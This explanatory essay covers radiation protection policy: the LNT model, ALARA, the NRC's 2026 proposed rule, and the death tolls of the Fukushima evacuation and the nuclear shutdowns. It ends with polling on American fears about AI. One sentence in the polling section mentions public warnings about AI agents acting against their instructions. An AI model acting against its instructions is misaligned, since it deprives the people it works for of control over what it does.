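If LNT is right, every reduction in dose prevents some cancer. That reasoning lies behind *ALARA*, the principle that radiation exposure should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limit. According to *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommended doses "as low as practicable" in 1959 and later changed the last word to "reasonably achievable". The ICRP is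 an independent body of specialists, so the principle came from experts rather than frightened voters, although the public debate over fallout in the late 1950s may have influenced the experts too.

People who argue about radiation rules often conflate three questions: whether LNT is true, whether it is a sensible assumption while nobody knows, and whether ALARA ever set a point at which companies could stop reducing doses. Someone can doubt LNT and still want regulators to use it, or think ALARA went too far even while accepting LNT.

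### How large is the risk?

The NRC uses an estimate of 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem. A person-rem is 1 rem received by one person, so 10,000 people who receive 1 rem each and 100,000 who receive a tenth of a rem each have the same collective dose. For one person who receives 25 millirem a year for 70 years, the calculation is

0.025 rem × 70 = 1.75 rem

1.75 × 5/10,000 = 0.000875, or about 0.09 deaths per 100 people.

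The same calculation for other doses gives the following results.

| Dose per year | Where the figure comes from | Total over 70 years | Extra cancer deaths per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 millirem | Current constraint on airborne releases from many licensed facilities | 0.7 rem | 0.04 |
| 25 millirem | Constraint the NRC proposed in 2026 | 1.75 rem | 0.09 |
| 100 millirem | Legal limit for the public | 7 rem | 0.35 |
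| 300 millirem | Natural background, low estimate | 21 rem | 1.05 |

About 20 in every 100 Americans die of solid (non-blood) cancers. Raising the annual dose from 10 to 25 millirem would add about one death for every 1,900 people who received the full amount all their lives, though hardly anyone would receive that much. The calculation assumes a hypothetical neighbor whose diet and habits lead to the highest exposure. When the EPA examined airborne releases from 412 facilities, it found that most caused doses of less than 1 millirem a year and none caused more than 10.

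Natural sources such as cosmic rays and radon gas give people 300 to 400 millirem a year, according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026). Trump's order called it irrational to require plants to protect people "against radiation below naturally occurring levels". The comparison helps us judge the size of the risk, but it does not show that the rules are irrational. Under LNT, natural radiation kills about 1 person in 100, and we put up with it mainly because most of it is hard to avoid. A plant should still prevent a much smaller dose if it can do so for a few dollars.

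For workers, though, the legal limit of 5 rem a year would by itself allow a serious risk. Workers who received that much every year for 40 years would each accumulate 200 rem, which at the same rate would add 10 cancer deaths per 100 workers. Few receive more than a small fraction of the limit. The NRC gives much of the credit to ALARA, though it also thinks companies have been too cautious. If ALARA were dropped, the added risk to workers would depend on how much their doses rose.

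### What studies of low doses have found

Suppose researchers compared two groups that were alike in every way except that one received extra radiation. With a baseline cancer death rate of 20 percent, the number of people they would need in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d is roughly

n = 2.5 / d²

At the public limit of 100 millirem a year, d is 0.0035, so researchers would need about 200,000 people in each group and would have to follow everyone until death. At 25 millirem they would need 3.3 million in each group, and at 10 millirem about 20 million. Even then, a slightly higher rate of smoking in one group could produce a larger difference than the radiation. Researchers therefore study people who received more radiation and extrapolate to lower doses.

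The most influential evidence comes from the survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Life Span Study has followed about 120,000 people since 1950, including some who were away from the cities. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from location and shielding, and compared death rates at different doses. In 2012 Kotaro Ozasa and colleagues reported that 10,929 of the 86,611 survivors with estimated doses had died of solid cancers by 2003. They attributed about 500 of those deaths to radiation. For someone who was 30 at the time of the bombing, the rate of death from solid cancer at age 70 was about 42 percent higher per gray. The best estimate of a threshold dose for added risk was zero, but the data could not rule out one as high as about 15 rem.

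LNT's critics reply that the survivors received their doses almost instantly, while a plant worker's dose is spread over decades, which gives the body time to repair the damage. The survivors' data are also least informative at the doses that matter most for regulation. The ICRP, which supports the use of LNT, wrote that the survivors' cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly obscure any effect.

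The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) avoids the problem of instant doses. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues published results for 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States whose employers had recorded their exposure with personal monitors. By the end of the study 103,553 had died, 28,089 from solid cancers. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. Counting only doses below 0.1 gray (about 10 rem) roughly doubled the estimate to 112 percent per gray, but with a wider interval of 45 to 180 percent.

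If the cancer death rate rises 52 percent per gray, a dose of 1.75 rem would raise it by about 0.9 percent. That is roughly 0.18 extra deaths per 100 people, twice the NRC's figure. This conversion is crude because it applies workers' relative risk to everyone, but it does not support the view that slow exposure is harmless.

Critics point out that INWORKS lacked smoking histories for most workers, that early monitors were imprecise, and that recorded doses left out medical X-rays. Smoking could produce a false result if workers with higher doses also smoked more. To test this, Richardson and colleagues excluded lung cancer, and the estimate changed only modestly. They also found a stronger association among workers hired later, when monitoring was better. These checks answer the objections about smoking and early monitors fairly well, but the estimates at the lowest doses are too uncertain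 to rule out zero risk.

The Million Person Study combines many groups of American workers and veterans, including nuclear plant workers, industrial radiographers, medical staff and soldiers who took part in bomb tests. Researchers are publishing its results group by group. Among about 135,000 nuclear plant workers, the clearest association with dose was for leukemia, and it was barely statistically significant. Critics of LNT cite groups in which solid cancers did not clearly increase with dose, but each group is much smaller than the whole study, so such a result is weak evidence of a threshold. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), in the American Nuclear Society's magazine Nuclear News, reported that results so far from both INWORKS and the Million Person Study support a linear association for some types of cancer, even at low doses.

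The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a technical body chartered by Congress, reviewed 29 studies in 2018. It judged that 20 gave LNT at least weak to moderate support, five gave none and four were inconclusive. A 2020 analysis that the NRC cites concluded that if a threshold exists, it is no higher than 1 rem.

Whether a threshold of 1 rem would make routine releases harmless depends on how the effects of radiation add up over time. If damage accumulates over a lifetime, everyone passes 1 rem from natural radiation by about age three, and any dose from a plant adds to the risk. If the body repairs damage quickly, a few millirem spread over a year might never matter. Overall, the evidence favors LNT over a high threshold and gives hormesis little support, but it can't show what happens at 25 millirem a year.

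### A sensible assumption if nobody knows?

When the NRC last overhauled its radiation rules, in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It adopted the linear no-threshold (LNT) model as a policy because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold below which radiation is harmless. The agency had therefore already conceded the critics' objection that LNT is unproven.

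A regulator who is unsure which model is right can average them. Suppose it gives LNT a 50 percent chance of being correct, a threshold above all the relevant doses 40 percent, and hormesis 10 percent. Suppose also that the benefit under hormesis would be as large as the harm under LNT. The expected harm per rem is then

0.5 × b + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 × b = 0.4 × b

which is 40 percent of the LNT figure. Even considerable doubt about LNT therefore reduces the expected harm by a factor of two or three, not to zero. To justify ignoring low doses altogether, one would need to be nearly certain of a threshold, or think hormesis about as likely as LNT.

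Another argument for LNT is consistency, because the EPA starts from the same assumption for other substances that cause cancer. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, warned in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) that a more lenient approach would make radiation "a privileged pollutant". The group also argued that the shape of the curve near zero matters less than people think, because nobody's dose is zero. A plant adds to the radiation people already receive from nature and medicine.

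Critics of LNT have a better case when they object to how people use it. Multiplying a tiny dose by a huge population can produce an alarming estimate of deaths that nobody could confirm. In 1977 the ICRP itself called linearity "a deliberately cautious assumption" and advised great caution in using the resulting estimates to choose between alternatives. Too much caution about radiation can do harm when the alternative is also dangerous, as when officials evacuate frail people. A regulator comparing two risks therefore needs its best estimate of each, since a cautious estimate of only one can skew the comparison.

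### Did ALARA have a stopping point?

On paper, ALARA allows companies to stop when further reductions become unreasonable. The NRC has a figure for deciding when that is: $5,200 per person-rem avoided, in 2014 dollars. It multiplied the amount society will pay to prevent one death by the cancer risk per rem. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, the figure implies

$5,200 / 0.0005 = $10.4 million per death prevented.

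A $1 million radiation shield that would spare a plant's workers 400 person-rem over its lifetime costs $2,500 per person-rem and is worth buying. If it would spare them only 50 person-rem, it costs $20,000 per person-rem, or $40 million per death prevented, and a company that applied ALARA as intended would leave it out.

According to the NRC, companies often buy that kind of shield. The amounts they will spend vary widely but are generally well above $5,200 per person-rem. The agency argued that inspectors and companies had gradually come to expect any available dose reduction, "without a reasonable stopping point". The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, had also complained that ALARA often led companies to minimize doses instead of weighing costs against benefits. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, supports the principle but told Nuclear News that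 people had "consistently misinterpreted" it.

This is a plausible account of how a reasonable rule becomes unreasonable. Inspectors risk nothing by questioning a high dose, while companies risk a penalty if they stop reducing doses early. But companies' spending does not prove that regulators forced it. A company may also reduce doses to attract workers, avoid lawsuits or satisfy its insurers. The Environmental Protection Network complained that the NRC had published no examples of the harm it attributed to excessive caution, and suggested guidance with explicit points at which companies may stop reducing doses. The NRC had already stated in its proposal that merely clarifying ALARA would not bring lasting change.

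If the NRC is right about company practice, some ALARA spending was out of proportion to the harm even if LNT is exactly true. That problem could be fixed without disproving LNT, and the NRC eventually chose a remedy that leaves LNT in place.

### From the petitions to the 2026 proposal

American radiation rules have not always become stricter. In 1990 the ICRP lowered its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, but the NRC kept its limit at 5. In 2014 the NRC asked for comments on bringing its rules closer to international recommendations. Most replies were unfavorable, largely because commenters doubted that the benefits would justify the cost, and the NRC abandoned the effort in 2016. Regulatory ratcheting may describe how companies applied ALARA, but not the limit for workers.

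In February 2015, the NRC received three petitions to stop relying on LNT. The petitioners also wanted to remove ALARA, double the worker limit to 10 rem a year and raise the public limit 100-fold to match. They argued that small doses are good for people, an idea known as hormesis. The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis and no authoritative scientific body that recommended using it in regulation. It also defended ALARA, saying the rule required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose.

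Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. It set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050 and directed the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the order's statement that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis". The order directed the NRC to re-examine both and consider fixed limits below which exposure would not need to be reduced further. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and those of some contractors, removed ALARA from its rules that year without a public rulemaking.

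The NRC published its own proposal on July 15, 2026. The agency declined to replace LNT because it found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. It rejected a system based only on fixed limits for the same reason. The proposal mainly changes what companies must do below the limits.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific model | LNT | A linear model, with less emphasis on the lack of a threshold |
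| Public limit | 100 millirem a year | Unchanged, with more room for exceptions |
| Worker limit | 5 rem a year, with a rarely practical procedure for exceeding it | Unchanged, but up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year average stays within 5 |
| Doses below the limits | ALARA | Specific duties at specific doses |
| Constraint on releases | 10 millirem a year for many facilities | 25 millirem a year |

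Under this "graded approach", a company would have to train workers who may receive more than 100 millirem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 500. Many of these duties already exist. The company could disregard expected doses to the public below 25 millirem and weigh the cost of reducing larger ones. If keeping releases under 25 millirem would cost more than it was worth, the company could propose a constraint between 25 and the public limit of 100.

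The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told the Associated Press that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). That fits the main limits but not the larger releases or the new exceptions. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, generally favors the graded approach, but she told Nuclear News that she did not see how the NRC could let workers exceed the annual limit without considering their lifetime exposure. By the standard estimate, receiving 10 rem in one year would raise a worker's chance of dying from cancer by 0.5 percentage points, and the proposal does not limit the total dose over a career. Martinez also thought workers should get personal dose monitors at 100 millirem a year, not 500.

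By early December 2026 the NRC had not issued a final radiation rule. The order's deadline was November 23, and in March the agency still expected to meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors, listed December 31 as the planned date for the final rule. By September its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed February 17, 2027. In October the NRC did complete a different rule, which lets applicants use test data from military and Energy Department reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

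### Does $9.53 million a year mean ALARA was cheap?

The NRC estimated that its proposal would save the industry $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and the NRC $704,000. The Environmental Protection Network divided the industry's savings among more than 17,000 license holders, including hospitals and universities, and got about $560 each. American nuclear plants produce electricity worth more than $40 billion a year. If ALARA had been a heavy burden, removing it would probably save the industry more than $9.53 million a year.

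The NRC did not subtract the cost of any additional cancers. Its draft analysis even listed increased exposure of workers and the public under "Benefits", with health effects of "unknown magnitude" that it expected to be minimal. But the agency's own figures show how much extra exposure would cancel out the industry's savings:

$9.53 million / $5,200 = about 1,830 person-rem a year.

That is about a tenth of a person-rem per license, and at the standard rate it would cause roughly one death a year. The $5,200 is in 2014 dollars, so after inflation even less exposure would be enough. Doses may not rise that much, since companies can keep their current programs, but then they will not save much either. Bahadori thought the savings could disappear if workers demanded higher pay for higher doses.

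The whole cost of ALARA is probably more than $9.53 million. Existing plants have already paid for their shielding, filters and remote-controlled equipment, and changing the rules won't recover that money, but designers of new reactors can still choose thinner walls or a simpler layout. Nieh expected little change at existing large reactors but thought that companies designing smaller ones could work faster with clearer requirements. If the proposal cut $5 million from the cost of each of ten new reactors a year, it would save about five times the NRC's estimate for the whole industry.

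But the NRC put no figure on such savings and discussed the effects it could not quantify only in general terms. The Environmental Protection Network asked the NRC to identify actual designs that ALARA had delayed or made more expensive, and pointed out that most construction takes place before any radioactive material is on the site. Supporters of advanced reactors usually describe them as safer, with less radioactive material to release, which should make the present rules easier to meet. The studies of construction costs also did not isolate the cost of limiting routine doses.

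The estimate is therefore good evidence that dropping ALARA would save existing license holders little, but weak evidence about what ALARA cost in the past or would cost in new designs. Anyone who blames radiation limits for the price of nuclear power needs cost figures for new designs, and the NRC had the best opportunity to produce them.

### Energy, politics and trust

Supporters of the proposal see ALARA as an obligation with no clear end. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, endorsed the change in *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026) and asked the NRC to review LNT and the dose limits next. The NRC argued that an unbalanced use of ALARA could do more harm to society than the radiation does, because it discourages nuclear energy. This is the best argument for relaxing the rules, since a country that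 builds fewer reactors may burn more coal or gas. But it depends on ALARA having prevented or delayed reactors, and the cost estimate does not show that it did.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has criticized the NRC since the 1970s, replied that the agency had no technical or practical basis for changing how it uses LNT or ALARA. One of the group's scientists, Chanese Forté, said regulation should not follow the "whims of the executive branch" or the wishes of companies that would profit, as Zhang reported. This criticism applies better to Trump's order than to the NRC's proposal. The NRC defended LNT, which it would have dropped if it had simply obeyed the White House. But it had also defended ALARA in 2021 and changed its mind only after Trump told it to reconsider. It still considers its 2021 description of ALARA accurate, so it mainly changed its view of how companies apply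 the rule.

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf made a broader argument in *Fission for Algorithms*, a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argued that a supposed AI arms race was serving as an excuse to weaken nuclear safety standards, including those on radiation, and the independence of nuclear regulators. The NRC's proposal partly supports this, because it cites global competition in "energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" among the reasons for urgent action. Demand for electricity can legitimately affect how much a society will spend to avoid a dose of 25 millirem, since delaying a reactor costs more when people need the power, but it doesn't affect whether that dose causes cancer. A regulator that cites demand should state the cost of delay openly and leave its estimate of the cancer risk unchanged.

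The NRC's independence is harder to judge from outside. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that Trump's orders had compromised that independence, partly because the agency must submit rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this and insisted that the agency makes its own decisions, according to Murphy (2026) in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*.

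The dispute also concerns whether strict limits calm public fear or feed it. In 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research center, suggested raising the public dose limit, partly to make people more willing to accept radiation. The argument is that when a limit is very low, people come to believe that anything above it is dangerous. Bahadori argued the opposite, that very low limits on releases make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants measurably harm the public. The Environmental Protection Network warned that weaker rules would give opponents of nuclear power "a crucial weapon". The dispute over krypton gas at Three Mile Island gives some support to that warning, since low dose estimates did not reassure residents who distrusted the NRC.

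## What harm came from avoiding nuclear power and radiation?

The limits on routine releases concern very small doses. Governments took much larger precautions after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Japan evacuated more than 100,000 people and shut down its reactors, and Germany closed almost half of its reactors. These measures reduced exposure to radiation and the chance of another accident, but researchers have linked each of them to deaths from other causes.

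Risk analysts call it a *risk trade-off* when a measure against one danger increases another. In the test for a worthwhile rule, p × L × r > C, the deaths that the measure causes count toward C. If we count only lives, a precaution is worthwhile when it prevents more deaths than it causes. Nobody can observe either number directly, because both depend on what would have happened without the precaution.

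### The Fukushima evacuation

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11 cut power to the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The next day the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometers to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 kilometers away to stay indoors, though they could leave if they wished. In April it extended the evacuation to places where residents would receive an extra 20 millisieverts (2 rem) or more in a year. By May 2012 about 160,000 people had left their homes, some voluntarily from outside the official zones, according to Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees* (2026).

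Japanese towns certify "disaster-related deaths", which are deaths from an injury that worsened or an illness brought on by the strain of life as an evacuee. The Reconstruction Agency's official count, *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), lists 3,810 such deaths by the end of 2025. Of these, 2,350 were in Fukushima Prefecture, and 2,112 of the Fukushima victims were 66 or older.

The timing of Fukushima's 2,350 disaster-related deaths suggests that the nuclear evacuation caused many of them. In Fukushima, 939 of these deaths, or 40 percent, came more than a year after the disaster, compared with only 57 of 1,404 in Iwate and Miyagi, the other two badly hit prefectures. Differences in how towns certify deaths may explain part of this gap. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) mentions problems with certification. The evacuation also did not cause all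 of Fukushima's deaths, because the earthquake and tsunami drove people from their homes too.

Radiation has killed far fewer people, if any. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, found no documented harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation. Projections of future cancers depend on the linear no-threshold model. One projection estimated 125 eventual deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100. Beyea, Lyman and von Hippel (2013) argued in *Accounting for long-term doses in "worldwide health effects"* that this projection left out years of exposure to contaminated ground and that the middle estimate should be closer to 1,000.

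It is tempting to set these figures against the 2,350 and conclude that the evacuation was a mistake. But they describe the radiation people received even though the government had moved those closest to the plant. The right comparison is with the deaths that the evacuation prevented. UNSCEAR estimated that it spared adults up to about 40 millisieverts (4 rem), depending on where they lived. If all 160,000 evacuees had avoided that much, the NRC's rate of 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem gives

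160,000 × 4 × 5/10,000 = 320 deaths prevented.

In the parts of Japan where people stayed, lifetime doses were up to four times the first-year dose, which would raise the figure to about 1,300. Both estimates are on the high side, since most evacuees avoided much less than 4 rem. But the evacuation spared some infants a thyroid dose of up to 500 milligrays, enough to raise the risk of thyroid cancer noticeably. Evacuating young children quickly was therefore much easier to justify than evacuating the very old.

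### The nursing homes of Minamisoma

The best evidence on the very old comes from Minamisoma. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, followed the residents of five nursing homes there, all 20 to 30 kilometers from the plant. After the disaster, the death rate rose 2.7-fold, from about 15 to 40 deaths per 100 person-years.

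The increase in the death rate varied greatly from home to home, and the distance traveled made no measurable difference. Three homes left without government help, and their residents arrived at places that had only thin floor mattresses and no medical supplies for three days. A rehabilitation center with its own medical service moved its residents once, with government support, and its death rate did not rise. Another home had similar support but still lost many residents, who were frailer to begin with.

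Since everyone in these homes left, Nomura and colleagues could not separate the effects of the evacuation from the shock of the earthquake. In *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) used two homes that did not evacuate, in nearby Soma, as a control. They then estimated how many days of life 191 residents and 184 staff of three Minamisoma homes would lose in four scenarios.

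| Scenario | Days lost to evacuation | Days lost to radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave on March 22, as most did | 11,000 | 0.1 |
| Prepare, and leave on June 20 | Not estimated | 27 |
| Stay, and receive 20 millisieverts | None | 1,100 |
| Stay, and receive 100 millisieverts | None | 5,800 |

Judging by the rates in Soma, about 880 of the 11,000 days would have been lost anyway. The residents therefore lost roughly 10,000 days, or 53 each, because of the hurried departure, which saved 27 days among residents and staff together. Nearly all of those 27 days were saved among the staff, because they were younger and had more time to develop cancer.

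Murakami and colleagues did not estimate how many people a later, better-prepared move would have killed, and any such deaths would make the comparison less lopsided. Staying had dangers of its own, because the homes were running short of medicine. Above all, nobody knew in March how much radiation was still to come. If losses keep rising in proportion to dose, leaving would have been the better choice once people expected more than about 175 millisieverts from staying. With damaged reactors out of control, that fear was not absurd. Murakami and colleagues declined to blame those who made the decision. Eco-Business' *Fukushima radiation may cause 1,300 cancer deaths, study finds* reported that one of the scientists behind the projection of 125 deaths defended evacuating for the worst case. But planning for the worst case also has to include the worst that the evacuation itself could do to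 the people being moved.

The managers of these homes chose to evacuate without an order from any regulator, partly from fear of radiation and partly because supplies were failing. The government's order of March 12 covered a different area and came too early for public pressure to have influenced it much. For its April standard, the government chose the strictest end of the 20 to 100 millisievert range that the ICRP recommends for reference levels in an emergency. UNSCEAR estimates that even if everyone had stayed for the first year, the average adult dose would have been well below 100 millisieverts in every evacuated municipality.

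### How many people should have moved for good?

A short evacuation while a reactor is out of control is easier to defend than keeping people away for years. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, examined long-term relocation with a measure called the J-value:

J = cost of the measure / the most it is worth paying for the life expectancy it adds

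A measure with a J-value above 1 costs too much for the life it saves. By this standard, Japan should not have relocated any of the 160,000 people for the long term. After the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, relocation was justified for only 9 to 22 percent of the 335,000 people the authorities eventually moved.

According to the University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*, the method supported moving people after Chernobyl if they would otherwise have lost at least nine months of life expectancy. The authorities moved 220,000 people in a second relocation that began in 1990. Even the 900 at greatest risk would have lost only three months by staying, less than the four and a half months the average Londoner loses to air pollution.

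The J-value counts only money and life expectancy. A family may want to avoid raising children on contaminated ground even if they know the risk is small, and that wish deserves some weight. But relocation also causes harms that life expectancy leaves out, such as lost homes, broken communities and stigma. We can't tell how much people value clean land from whether former residents return. In 11 evacuated municipalities the population is only about 20 percent of what it was, according to Asia News Network's *Reopened municipalities in Japan's Fukushima lure new residents* (2026). Some people surely stayed away because of radiation, but after years of exclusion many had jobs and schools elsewhere.

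### Germany's phase-out

Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from 17 reactors. Protests against nuclear power went back to the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl had reached much of the country. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed to close every reactor by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government then extended the deadline into the 2030s. After the accident, about 250,000 people demonstrated across Germany. The government suspended the extension almost at once and took eight older reactors offline. By May it had decided to close those eight for good and restore the 2022 deadline. The last three reactors shut down in April 2023.

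Under public pressure, German politicians decided to phase out nuclear power. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) found no change in the economics or environmental effects of German nuclear power that would have prompted the decision. To estimate the effects of the phase-out, they trained a machine learning model on hourly data to predict each German power plant's output from demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable power and other conditions. They ran the model once with the closures and once as though the reactors had stayed open, and used the difference as their estimate.

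Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost power. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and accounted for $8.7 billion of the $12.2 billion total yearly cost. That implies a value of about $7.9 million per death. Jarvis and colleagues lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the version they published in 2022, still mostly from deaths due to air pollution. The 1,100 figure comes from the earlier estimate and may be too high.

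This harm does not appear in ordinary statistics. Between 2010 and 2017, Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled, output from its coal plants stayed about level, wholesale electricity prices fell, and net exports of electricity rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours. According to the study, if the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar power would have replaced coal instead of nuclear power.

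The estimate depends on what Germany would have done without the closures. If the closures persuaded politicians to build renewables faster, some of the coal would have been burned even if the nuclear plants had stayed open. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) wrote that the results held after allowing for faster investment in renewables, and that the effects lasted through 2019. Those effects should shrink as coal plants close. If a later government would have restored the 2022 deadline even without Fukushima, the accident only brought the closures forward by a few years.

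The closures also removed the risk of an accident at those reactors. Suppose a catastrophic accident would cost €500 billion. Ten reactors had closed by 2017, so to justify a yearly cost of €3 billion, the chance of such an accident would have to be at least

€3 billion / (10 × €500 billion) = 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700 per reactor per year.

If Germany's nuclear closures cost €8 billion a year, the chance of a catastrophe would have to be 1 in 625 to justify them. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of any meltdown at 1 in 20,000, and the meltdown at Three Mile Island cost less than €2 billion. Someone who accepted 1 in 20,000 as the chance of a catastrophe would have to consider it 12 to 32 times as bad as its cost to support the closures. Some Germans may feel that way, as 81 percent supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. But Deschenes suspected that many of them lacked information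 about its costs, since a nuclear accident is easy to picture and a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power plant.

Closing a reactor removes almost all the danger of a meltdown there, so r is close to 1. On these estimates, the phase-out fails the test because of C.

### Japan's shutdowns

Japanese reactors stop regularly for inspection. After the Fukushima accident, ministers demanded extra safety tests and sought local consent before any restart, so one reactor after another stayed closed. Politicians therefore made the first decisions to keep reactors closed, before a new regulator began work in September 2012. The regulator issued stricter standards the following July, which utilities then had to meet. It had a sound technical reason, because Fukushima had shown that a tsunami could disable a plant's main and backup power together.

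After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions and much less in others, depending on how much each had relied on nuclear power. They estimated how much less electricity people used because of the higher prices, and then how many more died in very cold weather, when heating protects the old and the sick. Their estimate for 21 large cities was about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014.

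The researchers concluded that higher electricity prices had killed more people than the accident itself. That is true if the accident's toll means deaths from radiation. It is less clear if the toll includes deaths from the evacuation, because the estimated 1,280 deaths from higher prices are well below the 2,350 disaster-related deaths in Fukushima. But that estimate covers only 21 cities, which hold a minority of Japan's population, so the national figure would be higher.

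The estimate compares what happened with a counterfactual in which the reactors kept running and electricity stayed cheaper. The true effect could be smaller, because the government was also urging people to save electricity, which could have left homes colder at any price. Heating subsidies could have prevented many of the deaths even with every reactor closed, so the harm came partly from how Japan covered the cost of the closures. The estimate also omits the benefit of avoiding a second accident, which matters more in Japan than in Germany because Japan has frequent earthquakes. However, it leaves out deaths from the additional air pollution, which would increase the estimated harm.

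A short shutdown to check tsunami defenses would easily have passed the test. Once a reactor's owner had corrected the faults, the case for keeping it closed weakened with each winter.

### Who bore the harm

In all three cases, the people harmed by caution were hard to identify. An 85-year-old woman who caught pneumonia in an unfamiliar nursing home, a man with heart disease who lived downwind of a German coal plant, and a widow who turned off her heater in January would all have died of common causes. Researchers needed a statistical model to show that more people had died than usual. Victims of a second reactor accident would have been on television within hours, and everyone would have known which decision to blame.

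The evacuees are a partial exception, because Japanese towns examine disaster-related deaths individually when families apply for condolence money. No such procedure exists for people who died from coal smoke or in cold homes.

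## What do people fear about AI, and do experts fear the same things?

Americans are alarmed about AI, though it was not among the issues they cared about most in the 2026 elections. Most think AI is developing too fast, and nearly three-quarters are at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. Many also worry about more immediate problems, such as crime, lost jobs and higher electricity bills. AI experts share several of these fears but tend to see less risk overall, and they disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe.

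### How worried are people?

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent considered it too fast and 8 percent too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27 percent thought it was about right.

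A similar question in February let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did. Still, 63 percent answered "too quickly" and only 19 percent thought the pace was about right, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two polls were seven months apart, but the comparison suggests that people who think AI is moving too fast are not just guessing because they lack a "not sure" option.

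Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on September 30, asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent of respondents were very concerned, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. These answers do not measure how likely people think such a disaster is, since someone could reasonably be very concerned whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 50 percent.

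The poll also followed a series of public warnings about AI agents acting against their instructions, which may have raised concern. But people's general view of AI had hardly changed. In September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March.

Because wording affects the answers so much, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. It includes only polls that recruited people at random, because online panels open to anyone can be badly wrong. In one such panel, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3 percent with a random sample. The table shows three of the five surveys, plus the AP-NORC poll.

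| Poll (2026) | Adults | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | More harm than good in daily life: 55% | More good than harm: 34% |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Extremely bad for society: 17% | Extremely good for society: 2% |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 | Developing too fast: 64% | Developing too slowly: 8% |

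The share of people with a positive view was 9 percent in one of the first two polls and 34 percent in the other, largely because Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 percent chose. But more people were negative than positive in all five surveys that Roser compared. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one when Pew first asked its question in 2021, and by more than five to one in 2026.

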